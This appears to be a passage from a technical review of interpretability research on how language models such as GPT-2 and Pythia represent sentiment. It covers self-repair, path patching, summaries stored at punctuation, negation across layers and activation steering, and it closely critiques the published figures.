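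Non-linear traces of sentiment can also remain. For example, if the positive states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both means are (0, 0), but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every positive state and −1 for every negative one. MLPs are non-linear, so a later layer could detect such a pattern. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of texts used to fit the eraser, so equal means for film adjectives in a template do not imply equal means for whole reviews.

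### Self-repair

Later components may also make up for part of what an ablation removes, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could otherwise have explained the redundancy.

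*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads, including those of Pythia-1B. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on another text, then compared the resulting change in the logits with the head's direct contribution. For many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the direct contribution but not zero.

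One cause of self-repair is that some components normally work against others. In the task with Mary and John, three heads of GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output, and two later heads normally push that name's score down. When the first three are ablated, the later two have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the score by less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

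Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way, without any component switching on in response to damage. On a true-or-false task in four larger models, they varied the signal in one or two important neurons and measured the contribution E of each later component. Within the normal range of the signal,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, "own" is the part that does not depend on the altered neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component counteracts the signal. Suppose a signal adds 5 to the logit difference and a counteracting component with γ = −2 subtracts 2. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the logit difference falls by 3 instead of 5.

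Other components may provide a real backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such backups by ablating the main components first and then checking which of the others have become more important. One could test sentiment the same way by removing the DAS direction and searching for a second direction that matters only once the first is gone.

Tigges and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible reason their interventions don't account for all of the model's performance. Ablating at every layer limits self-repair because later components can't restore the value along the removed direction. They can still write sentiment along other directions or change the scores of the answer words directly. If the model has components that counteract the sentiment direction, the 71% fall in the logit difference understates the direction's own contribution, because the ablation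 also removes their opposing effect, which makes the fall smaller.

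## Sentiment stored at commas, periods and repeated nouns

Ablating the sentiment direction at every position shows that Pythia-2.8b relies on it, but does not show where in the text the model stores sentiment or how that information reaches the last word. Tigges and colleagues found two routes in prompts such as "I thought this movie was superb, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the first, attention heads at "is" take the sentiment directly from "superb" and "loved". In the second, which they call the summarization motif, earlier heads copy the sentiment to a token that has none of its own, such as a comma or the second "movie", and later heads read it from there.

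They compare it to BERT, which was designed with a special token for collecting information about a whole text. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such token. A summary can only come after the words it summarises, and the comma or period that ends a phrase is the first place where the whole phrase is available.

### Path patching

To trace these routes, the researchers used path patching, a method from earlier work on how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. Patching a head's output in the ordinary way lets the change spread to everything the model computes later. This shows that the head matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching follows one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver:

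1. Run both prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Take the receiver's input x from the base run and exchange only the sender's contribution to it. If the sender wrote s in the base run and s′ in the source run, the new input is x − s + s′.
3. Run the base prompt again with this input to the receiver, let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

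The second step works because the residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can replace a single term. Suppose that ordinary patching of a head lowers the logit difference by 10%, while path patching from the head to the final state lowers it by 3%. The head's direct effect is then 3%, and most of its influence passes through later components. The experimenter can find out which ones by making each later component the receiver in turn.

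Tigges and colleagues began with the final state as the receiver and kept the heads that changed the logit difference by at least 5%. They looked at where these heads attend, made some of the heads the next receivers, and worked backwards. They multiplied the attention from position i to position j by the length of the value vector at j, giving A_ij‖v_j‖, because a head can attend strongly to a position and still copy almost nothing from it.

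### Nine attention heads in GPT-2 small

On the movie-review template, four of GPT-2 small's 144 heads passed the 5% threshold: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. (Heads are written as layer.head, both counted from zero.) Head 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie", and 9.2 attended to both it and the adjective. With these two as receivers, path patching identified heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from the second "movie" back to the adjective and verb. Lower thresholds added 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9.

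| Role | Heads | Takes sentiment from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | adjective and verb | second "movie" |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | second "movie" | final "is" |
| Mixed reader | 9.2 | adjective and second "movie" | final "is" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | adjective and verb | final "is" |

Every component that writes sentiment is in an earlier layer than every component that reads it, which fits this account. Patching whole attention layers also supports it, because their output mattered at the second "movie" but not at the adjective or verb, where the words already supply the sentiment.

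The summary route is fairly weak in this model. Path patching from head 7.1 through the two readers shifted the logit difference by 7%, and patching from head 7.5 shifted it by 4%. If these effects are additive, the two strongest writers account for about a tenth of the logit difference, so most of the sentiment must reach "is" by other routes, including the direct readers. The experiment shows that a summary exists and has an effect, but GPT-2 small could probably classify most of these reviews without it.

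To check that the circuit works through the sentiment direction, the researchers patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb. Changing only the value along this direction flipped 58.3% of predictions and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. Changing all directions flipped 97% and lowered it by 75%. The logit difference figures presumably use the scale from the swapping experiments, on which a typical answer flips at 50%, because an average fall of 75% could hardly flip nearly every answer if 100% meant a difference of zero. On that scale, the sentiment direction produces 73% of the effect of changing all directions (54.8 out of 75), which the flip rates again understate.

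This is evidence that the direction accounts for most of the circuit's effect, at least on this template. Testing only one template can't distinguish heads that handle sentiment in general from heads that handle "This movie is". Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest patching experiments on more varied sentences.

### Two people and a party

A model could succeed on the movie review by adding up all the sentiment in the prompt, because the review has only one opinion. That doesn't work on a second dataset, ToyMoodStory. In one story, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while Jack loves parties and joins them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The metric is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". The positive and negative words balance, so the model has to identify Jack's preference. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that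 could do this.

This difficulty is an example of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If a model simply added up vectors for the words in a sentence, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that representations in seven models, including GPT-2-XL and Pythia-12b, are close to a sum of pairs, each combining a word with its role. In one example, they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A sentiment activation is a single number, so it can't identify a person. Storing each preference at its own comma keeps the two separate, but the model still needs another way to find the right comma.

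In Pythia-2.8b, the sentiment seems to move in stages. The five most important heads at the final "very" attended mainly to the two preceding words, which are the repeated name and "feels". The strongest attention from those two words went to the comma after the relevant preference, as in "Jack loves parties,". Three of the five heads also carried information from the comma to the name and "feels". Head 12.17 was the most important of the heads that did only this. A head can do both because it runs at every position, and a head in a later layer can use the output of an earlier one.

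Path patching into heads 12.2 and 12.17 had the largest effect when the paths started at the comma. Tigges and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these heads rely "partially" on the comma, and in 2024 that they rely on it "primarily". They found some components that write to the comma but did not work out this part of the circuit. The party stories therefore show much more about how the model retrieves a stored preference than about how it stores one.

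### Why the researchers froze attention

Tigges and colleagues compared the commas with the phrases before them by patching value vectors while keeping the attention pattern frozen. Otherwise, patching a comma could also have changed how strongly later heads attended to it. A small effect might then have occurred because those heads attended more to other words, not because the comma held little information.

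They ran three versions in Pythia-2.8b, each time replacing values with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed:

- Patching the phrases before the commas, with the commas and periods held at their original values, changed the logit difference by −38%.
- Patching the two commas and two periods changed it by −37%.
- Patching all value vectors changed it by −75%.

Holding the punctuation fixed in the first version is essential because the commas would otherwise pick up the reversed preference from the phrases. The first result therefore measures what reaches the answer without passing through punctuation. Since the two parts are nearly equal and add up to the whole, the researchers concluded that half of the phrases' effect goes through the summaries. (The 2023 version reports the same −37% but describes the patch as covering "the two commas alone", so it is unclear how much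 the periods contribute.)

Copying value vectors involves no training, so the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz trace to training objectives can't arise here. But because attention is frozen, these figures exclude any influence the preference may have on which words the heads attend to.

The even split does not hold in general. The table gives the results for the six other models as well, in percent.

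| Model | All value vectors | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Punctuation as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75 | −38 | −37 | 49 |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152 | −46 | −68 | 45 |
| Mistral-7b | −155 | −16 | −100 | 65 |
| Gemma-2b | −152 | −68 | −42 | 28 |
| Gemma-7b | −120 | −42 | −52 | 43 |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181 | −71 | −72 | 40 |
| Qwen-7b | −145 | −32 | −36 | 25 |

These percentages seem to be relative to the original logit difference, so −100% would remove the preference and −200% would reverse it completely. If so, patching every value vector reverses the average answer in all the models except Pythia-2.8b, which the researchers studied most closely.

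Punctuation has a substantial effect in every model, which is good evidence that the motif is not specific to Pythia. The size of the effect varies a lot. In Mistral-7b, patching four punctuation marks is enough to remove the preference, and the phrases have little effect without them. In Gemma-2b, the phrases matter more.

In all six additional models, the separate effects of the two parts add up to much less than the full effect, from 47% of it in Qwen-7b to 79% in Qwen-1.8b. Some of the missing effect may come from the words after the comma, "and joins them whenever possible", which also differ between the two stories but belong to neither part as the paper describes them. The two parts may also have a larger effect together than their separate effects added up. In either case, the "half" figure is fair for Pythia-2.8b but doesn't hold for language models in general.

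The routes through phrases and commas also use partly different heads. When the researchers measured each head's response in Pythia-2.8b, some heads responded mainly to patched phrases and others mainly to patched commas, while one responded strongly to both. This makes it less likely that heads simply attend to any position with a strong sentiment activation, because then the same heads should respond in both cases.

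### More text between the preference and the question

The model might rely on summaries more when the original words are further away. To test this, Tigges and colleagues put irrelevant sentences after each preference, for instance about the colour of the person's hat and when he wears it. They shortened the preferences to sentences like "John loves parties." and compared the effect of patching the period with that of patching the words before it.

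| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of period ÷ effect of phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the period has 15% more effect than the phrase. The ratio of their effects rises steadily from 0.29 to 1.15, which could mean that the period's effect grows, the phrase's effect shrinks, or both. If the period's effect stayed the same, the phrase's effect would have to fall to about a quarter of its original size (0.29 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.25). The model would then be losing access to the original words without making more use of the summary. The published ratios can't distinguish these cases, but the separate effects would.

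The filler also contains commas and periods, where the model could store another copy of the preference. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts. This is plausible, but 22 tokens is only about one sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about documents of several pages.

### Commas in real film reviews

In the party stories, the commas come right after the preferences. Treebank reviews are more varied, and the researchers did not select commas that end a phrase with strong sentiment. They used the same reviews as when they ablated the direction at every position.

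| Ablation in Pythia-2.8b, at every layer | Accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Whole state, commas only | 81% | −17% |
| Sentiment direction, every position | 62% | −71% |

Ablating the whole state means replacing each comma's state with the average comma state from the dataset. The new state still marks the position as a comma but no longer carries anything specific to the review. This ablation has almost the same effect as removing only the value along the sentiment direction, which suggests that nearly all the information the model uses from commas for this task lies along that direction. The similarity is some of the best evidence that the direction describes what the model itself stores, because a direction found with DAS might have had an exaggerated effect.

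However, this match is between averages, so the two ablations may change the answers on different reviews. Since the effects of separate directions roughly add up, the other directions must contribute about zero on average, but they could still raise the logit difference in some reviews and lower it in others.

Ablating the direction at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, and ablating it at every position lowers accuracy by 38. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy passes through commas. Measured by logit difference, the share is only about a quarter (18 out of 71). That is probably the better estimate of how much of the signal depends on commas, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips.

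There is also no comparison between commas and other neutral tokens. Ablating the direction at every "the" or "and" would show whether commas are special or whether sentiment spreads to most words that follow an opinion.

### Punctuation in other tasks

Later work suggests that this comparison should include small function words. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each token's states reveal about the text before it by combining the token's states from all layers into one vector and training a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners (words like "the"), prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives.

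The poor result for nouns doesn't contradict the GPT-2 circuit, because it is an average over Wikipedia articles, where few nouns have the role of the second "movie". The method shows that a trained decoder can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the prompts of two benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 39.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 42.0% to 37.7% on BABILong, in which the relevant facts are scattered through long texts. Three other models also did worse on both. The larger losses on long texts are consistent with models storing information at punctuation, but deleting punctuation also makes a text harder to parse, so the losses may not come from missing summaries.

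*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the sentiment work, because it also uses GPT-2 small. The researchers fine-tuned the model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" and set the states of some tokens to zero at one layer. Punctuation counts as necessary if accuracy falls sharply when only its states are zero, and as sufficient if accuracy stays high when all the other states are zero. Periods and question marks together were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one layer of a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, and in no layer of a Gemma model with 2 billion.

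Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in layer 4 and in the last five layers. In the example, the question mark is the last token. If the model produces its answer there, the information has to reach that position by the final layer, whether or not the model uses punctuation to store it.

The results for periods are harder to interpret. Zeroing only the periods in layer 4 ruined accuracy, even though the question mark alone was enough to preserve it at that layer. The periods can't have held information missing everywhere else, because the question mark was intact in both runs. Chauhan and colleagues propose that the many other tokens "dilute" the question mark, and they found that accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of these tokens. Alternatively, zeroed states may disrupt the later layers in ways that have little to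 do with storage.

Their swapping experiment avoids this problem. They replaced the state at the first period with the state from another prompt, then asked about a fact from that other prompt. In GPT-2, this worked best in layer 4, the same layer where replacing the words of the first sentence stopped working well. This is consistent with the model moving a sentence's content to its period over the first few layers. DeepSeek's results also peaked in layer 4, where about 60% of answers followed the swapped period, compared with about 20% in other layers. The swap had little effect in Gemma.

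By contrast, patching punctuation in Gemma-2b changed the logit difference by 42% in the party stories. The two results are compatible because the Gemma versions, tasks, training and interventions all differ. Together they show that whether a model stores information at punctuation can depend on how the model has to use that information.

### Neurons that write along the direction

The circuits for both tasks consist of attention heads because the researchers studied few other components. MLPs can't move information between positions, but they can change the sentiment at a position once attention has brought in the context. A brief appendix covers individual neurons in GPT-2 small, though Tigges and colleagues describe it as anecdotal.

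Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between these vectors and the sentiment direction. Most were close to zero, but a few neurons were much more closely aligned with it than the rest. They looked up some of these on Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts on which a neuron is most active:

- Neuron 1605 in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "would not hesitate".
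- Neuron 671 in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't".
- Neuron 828 in layer 6 seems to respond to "however" and similar phrases after something negative.
- Neuron 1237 in layer 6 responds strongly to "but" after "not bad".

All four neurons respond to combinations of words in which the sentiment changes or is about to change. A neuron can do this because it applies a threshold to its input, so "not" and "hesitate" together can activate it when neither would alone.

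The researchers traced the input to the "hesitate" neuron by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". A neuron's input is approximately a sum of contributions from earlier components, so they could calculate how much each component added to the difference. The main contributors were three attention heads, one in layer 1 and two in layer 3, and the MLP in layer 2. The layer-1 head attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". Only a few neurons in the MLP made large contributions, and one of these responds to words like "not" and "don't", and also to "hesitate" after "always".

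These examples show how attention and MLPs could together compute the sentiment of a phrase from its words. The evidence for the neurons is weaker than for the attention heads because the researchers chose neurons from the extremes of the distribution and judged them by the texts that activate them most. They added up contributions to show what enters a neuron in an ordinary run, but did not ablate or patch the neurons to measure their effect on the model's answers.

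## Negation and context across the layers of GPT-2

In "I would not hesitate", the verb is negative but the sentence is favourable. The film-review template can't separate word sentiment from sentence sentiment, because its adjectives always agree with the review as a whole. A direction fitted on the template could therefore capture the sentiment of the word, the sentence, or a mixture of both, and this should depend on the layer. At the embedding, the state at "hesitate" reflects only the word and its position, so any influence of "not" has to come from later layers.

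### Three short sentences

Tigges and colleagues looked for this influence in GPT-2 small with the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." They took the 2-means direction from the first layer and computed each word's sentiment activation after every layer. "Fail" and "doubt" started negative and became positive after a few layers, while "like" went from positive to negative. Running the sentences as separate prompts gave almost the same pattern, so "doubt" does not become positive merely because a favourable sentence comes before it.

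The change in activation is exactly what the layers in between write along the direction d:

h₁₀·d = h₁·d + (outputs of layers 2 to 10)·d

GPT-2's layers add a positive amount at a negated "fail" and a negative amount at a negated "like", so negation can't work by adding the same amount to every word. Suppose "good" has an activation of +1 and "bad" −1. Adding −2 would correctly turn "good" into −1, but it would also turn "bad" into −3. The effect of "not" has to depend on the word it negates. Tigges and colleagues suspect that this happens largely in MLPs, where they found neurons that respond to combinations such as "not" and "hesitate".

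To put numbers on the effect, the researchers wrote 27 similar examples and compared the negated word's activation after the first and tenth layers.

| Method | Sign changed | Number of examples | Median size of flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 27 | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 26 | 107% |
| 2-means | 96% | 26 | 69% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 24 | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 21 | 44% |

The 2024 version defines the size of a flip relative to the initial activation. The size is probably how far the activation ends up on the other side of zero, so with 2-means, a word that starts at −1 would typically end at about +0.69. It can't be the total change, because that exceeds 100% whenever the sign changes.

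Nearly all the examples flip, but the experiment lacks a control without negation. If "doubt" in "I doubt it" also became positive by layer 10, the flips would not be evidence of an effect of negation. A general drift towards positive values can't explain the three sentences, because "like" moves the other way, but a reversal of the whole axis between layers could. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. Probes trained on early layers to tell a model's successes from its failures were wrong about 86% of the time on late layers in two models, much worse than guessing. The paper notes that states can drift enough to cause this without changing sign. For GPT-2, a reversal would require later layers to write in the direction opposite to a word's own sentiment in every sentence. That seems less likely than an effect of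 negation, but testing a few affirmative sentences would settle the question.

### Where a direction transfers best

Tigges and colleagues patched each layer's own direction in Treebank phrases to see how the effect on the output depends on the layer. They added "Overall the movie was very" to each phrase and compared the logits of "good" and "bad". In GPT-2 small and three Pythia models, and later in Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B, directions tended to transfer best near the middle of the network.

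Like the adverb results, this suggests that the direction is more than a property of the token embeddings. The researchers speculate that models form abstract concepts in the middle layers. They also looked at the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, where Pythia-2.8b's sentiment activations made intuitive sense in intermediate layers but not in the first couple. The tokenizer splits many French words, so the model has to combine several tokens before it can represent a word's sentiment. The researchers judged the activations by eye, and none of the models was very good at French.

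The peak in the middle layers could occur even if the model has no special stage there for abstract sentiment. In the early layers, a direction fitted on single adjectives may miss the sentiment of phrases like "not good". Late in the model, few layers remain to carry a change at the adjective to the final word, and the model increasingly uses the state at the adjective to predict the next token.

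### Patching all twelve layers

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, tested whether early layers detect the sentiment of words and middle layers adjust it to the context. Hatua swapped activations between paired sentences at each of GPT-2's 12 layers in turn, and measured the effect with a linear probe on the final layer rather than with GPT-2's next-word predictions. The probe classified sentiment with 95% accuracy on held-out data.

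The results for single words matched the hypothesis. Swapping activations at a sentiment word had the most effect in layers 0 to 3, with a peak at layer 0. The effects in these layers also varied little with the rest of the sentence, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in layers 4 to 11.

To study how GPT-2 handles context, Hatua used 8,000 pairs of texts that covered negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other changes. Eight kinds of change, including simple negation ("nice" against "not nice") and sarcasm, had their largest effect at layer 11, the last layer. The others peaked in layers 0 to 2. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 integrates most context late, through a single shared mechanism.

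Although there is no peak, the middle layers (4 to 7) account for 39% of the total effect, more than the third expected if every layer contributed equally. Layers 8 to 11 account for 46% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It describes 14 kinds of change in the data but 15 in the results, and "conditional vs actual" ("would have been outstanding if not for" against "was outstanding despite") appears in both the early and the late group. The published shares of 57% and 43% fit 8 and 6 out of 14, so this kind probably belongs only in the late group. Hatua also reports that 13 kinds share layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three, although at least six kinds peak in layers 0 to 2. A kind's peak layer must be among its top three, so the two results can't come from the same ranking. The conference abstract of *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* calls the mechanism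 a "distributed semantic hub", while the full paper rejects its own hypothesis of distributed processing.

The paper is inconsistent about which changes are lexical and which are contextual. It describes the 1,000 "lexical" cases as negation, sarcasm and other changes of context, while its contextual dataset includes plain word swaps such as "incredible" for "abysmal". These swaps peak at layer 11, but the same kind of change peaked at layer 0 in the word-level experiment. Context can't explain the difference, because only the sentiment word changes. The sarcasm cases are also unclear, since one pair contrasts "Perfect, amazing weather" with "Perfect, decent weather", which changes the strength of a word but leaves the sarcasm in place.

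### Why the same computation can peak early, late or in the middle

The most likely explanation is that the location of the peak depends on which positions the patch covers and where the experimenter measures the result. Information about a word's sentiment starts at that word and moves towards the end of the text. In the GPT-2 small circuit for film reviews, all six heads that bring sentiment to the final word are in layers 8 to 11. Hatua associates these layers with context, but the film reviews contain no negation or sarcasm.

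Suppose that 10% of a word's sentiment has reached the last position by an early layer, 50% by a middle layer and 90% by a late one. Suppose also that a direction fitted on adjectives captures 30%, 60% and 30% of the signal at these depths. These invented numbers give four different profiles for one computation:

| What the patch replaces | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the word | 90% | 50% | 10% |
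| Whole state at the last position | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Whole state at every position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Value along the direction, every position | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Tigges and colleagues measured something like the last row. Hatua's word-level experiment resembles the first row, and we would expect a late peak from patches that reach the position the probe reads. At layer 11, only one layer remains before the probe, so a patch there nearly replaces the probe's input. The two studies can both be right because Tigges and colleagues tested where a direction carries over to new text, while Hatua tested where replacing activations most affects the final state. Neither result identifies the step that combines "not" with "good".

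Other models show the same profiles. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Replacing the state at a single position with one from a run without the instruction had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. When the model had obeyed, the same patch raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer tested. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), patching in an ambiguous word's state from another context made the predictions resemble those of that context, with an overlap of about 0.3 for early layers, 0.75 for middle layers and 0.95 for late ones. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found full recovery of the correct answer at every layer of StableLM-2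 1.6B, which doesn't show where the model computes it.

A profile's highest point can be misleading even when the profile isn't flat. For example, Venkatesh reports the peak layers for good and bad news, but a peak layer alone doesn't show whether the profile has a sharp peak or a broad plateau.

Six kinds of change in Hatua's data peak early, so closeness to the probe does not explain all the results. The clearest case is domain context, which peaks at layer 2 and is strongest at layers 2, 3 and 4. One of its pairs contrasts a "haunting" horror movie with a "haunting" romantic comedy. "Horror" is an emotional word, so the effect could again come from a single word. Adding "not" also lengthens one sentence in a pair, so the positions no longer line up, and a patch may put the state for "not" where "good" was.

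### Negation in other experiments

Patching the output of one attention layer changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, not what earlier layers have already added. A single component can therefore have its largest effect in the middle of the network, while the accumulated residual stream has its largest effect at the end.

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, patched attention outputs in GPT-2 small at the last token before the prediction. They used pairs such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and found the largest effects around layers 4 and 5, especially in heads 5.11 and 4.4. Their score is

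log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

and they count a positive value as a failure. This is an odd choice if the target fits the affirmative sentence, because a model that understands "not" should make such a target less probable. The patching result is also hard to interpret. Inserting outputs from the affirmative sentence raised the score, so it made the target less probable in the negated sentence. On average the target was already less probable there, so the patch moved the prediction further from the affirmative sentence rather than closer to it. The heads affect the prediction, but this is weak evidence that they carry the negation. On an outside set of 360 pairs, ablating the heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755.

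*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) gives clearer support for a peak in the attention outputs of the middle layers. It patched Llama 3.2 1B and found the largest effect at layer 10, mainly in the attention output at the last token. The peak stayed there when the researchers patched one, three or five layers at a time.

The most detailed account of negation comes from work on larger models and factual questions. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama, by layer 4, a classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the state at the negated word. Attention around layer 14 then carried a representation of the negated phrase to the last position. For example, after "not gas" these layers promoted "solid".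 Words related to the negated concept were among the most promoted in over 80% of examples, and the original concept was among the most suppressed in over 30%. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly construct a new meaning and, to a lesser extent, suppress the old one.

On a sentiment axis, suppressing "good" would move its activation towards zero, while constructing "bad" would move it past zero. The sentiment flips in GPT-2 go past zero, which fits construction better than suppression, provided that the axis keeps its meaning across layers.

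A model can also represent negation and still give the wrong answer, as Llama does. Adding "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction for 97.4% of prompts, but the correct answer had the higher logit for only 50.5% of the negated ones. Disabling attention from a middle-to-late layer onwards raised this to 67.8%, because some heads in those layers promote the answer that would be correct without "not". Zhou and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best result, so the gain is somewhat optimistic. A late layer can therefore have a large effect on negated sentences by counteracting negation.

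Directions for negation also vary in what they capture. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature at layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B responds to the negation word itself, one at layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B responds to words in a negated context, and one at layer 10 of Qwen3.5-9B responds to both. In all four languages tested, each feature can change whether the model treats a sentence as negated.

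### Separating the word from the sentence

A better experiment would vary the word and the negation independently, using phrases of equal length:

| | With "very" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive word | very good | not good |
| Negative word | very bad | not bad |

Averaging over many adjectives, one can compute two directions from the states at the adjective:

word sentiment = (very good + not good) − (very bad + not bad)

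sentence sentiment = (very good + not bad) − (very bad + not good)

The first contrast cancels sentence sentiment because each side has one favourable and one unfavourable phrase. In the second, each side has one positive and one negative word, so word sentiment cancels instead. At the embedding, the second contrast is zero because the state at "good" is the same after "very" and "not". The model begins to combine the adjective with the word before it at the first layer where this contrast clearly differs from zero on new adjectives.

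The next step would be to patch each direction separately, at each layer and position, and measure whether GPT-2 predicts words like "great" or "terrible". If the middle layers compute sentence sentiment and later layers use it, patching the second direction at the adjective should change the prediction from the middle layers onwards, until attention heads have copied the information elsewhere. If GPT-2 combines the words only at the end, patching this direction should have little effect at the adjective in any layer and should change the prediction only at the last position in layers 8 to 11.

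The experiment should run the same patching procedure on plain word swaps. If they also peak at layer 11 when the patch covers the last position, a late peak for negation is not evidence that the model integrates negation late. GPT-2 small may also get many of the negated phrases wrong, so the experiment should record both whether the final answer is correct and whether "not" moves the logit difference in the right direction.

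## Steering with "Love" minus "Hate"

The experiments so far mostly changed a model's state and measured its next answer. With steering, we can also see what the model goes on to write. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL without training anything, using the states from only two short prompts. GPT-2-XL is the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers.

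### How the addition works

Suppose the aim is a loving continuation of "I hate you because". The method has four steps:

1. Run "Love" and "Hate" through the model separately and store their states just before layer 6. If one prompt has fewer tokens, pad its end with spaces.
2. At each position, subtract the "Hate" state from the "Love" state.
3. Multiply the differences by a coefficient c, here 5.
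4. Run "I hate you because" up to layer 6, add the results to the states at its first positions, and let the remaining layers finish.

The new state at position i is

hᵢ + c (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the states on "Love" and "Hate". Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked this example from 30 attempts because they wanted a striking change without profanity. For their other demonstrations, they showed the best of three.

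GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens at the start of a text, so "Love" needs one space of padding. The prompts line up as follows:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added five times | start marker | Love | space | – | – |
| Subtracted five times | start marker | H | ate | – | – |

The start marker has the same state in both short prompts, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the addition changes only the states at "I" and "hate". "Hate" is split into "H" and "ate", and because information flows only forwards, the state at "H" can't reflect the "ate" that follows. The vector added at "I" is therefore the state at "Love" minus the state at "H", and the vector added at "hate" is the state at the space after "Love" minus the state at "ate". Part of the vector must reflect the difference between a whole word and a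 fragment, so the two prompts aren't a clean contrast pair.

Later words pick up the change by attending to these two positions. Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector further along the prompt has a stronger effect, but adding it at the last position breaks the grammar. With a "wedding" vector at the end of "I went up to my friend and said", the five most probable next words included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". The state at the last position directly determines the next word, so the model predicted words that would fit after "wedding" but not after "said".

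The added vectors are also very large. "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the state it is added to, and the researchers estimate that with their coefficient of 10, about 90% of the altered state comes from the steering vector. If "Love" minus "Hate" has a similar relative length, then with a coefficient of 5 the original state makes up only about a sixth of the altered state at "hate". GPT-2-XL may write something kind partly because the addition has overwritten the word "hate".

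Adding random vectors of the same length would test this. Turner and colleagues found that a random vector as long as "Anger" minus "Calm" had little visible effect, and that one ten times as long changed the text but left it coherent. But the example they print is "I think you're", which has no hostile word to erase, so the same control at "I" and "hate" would be more informative.

### Why subtract a second prompt?

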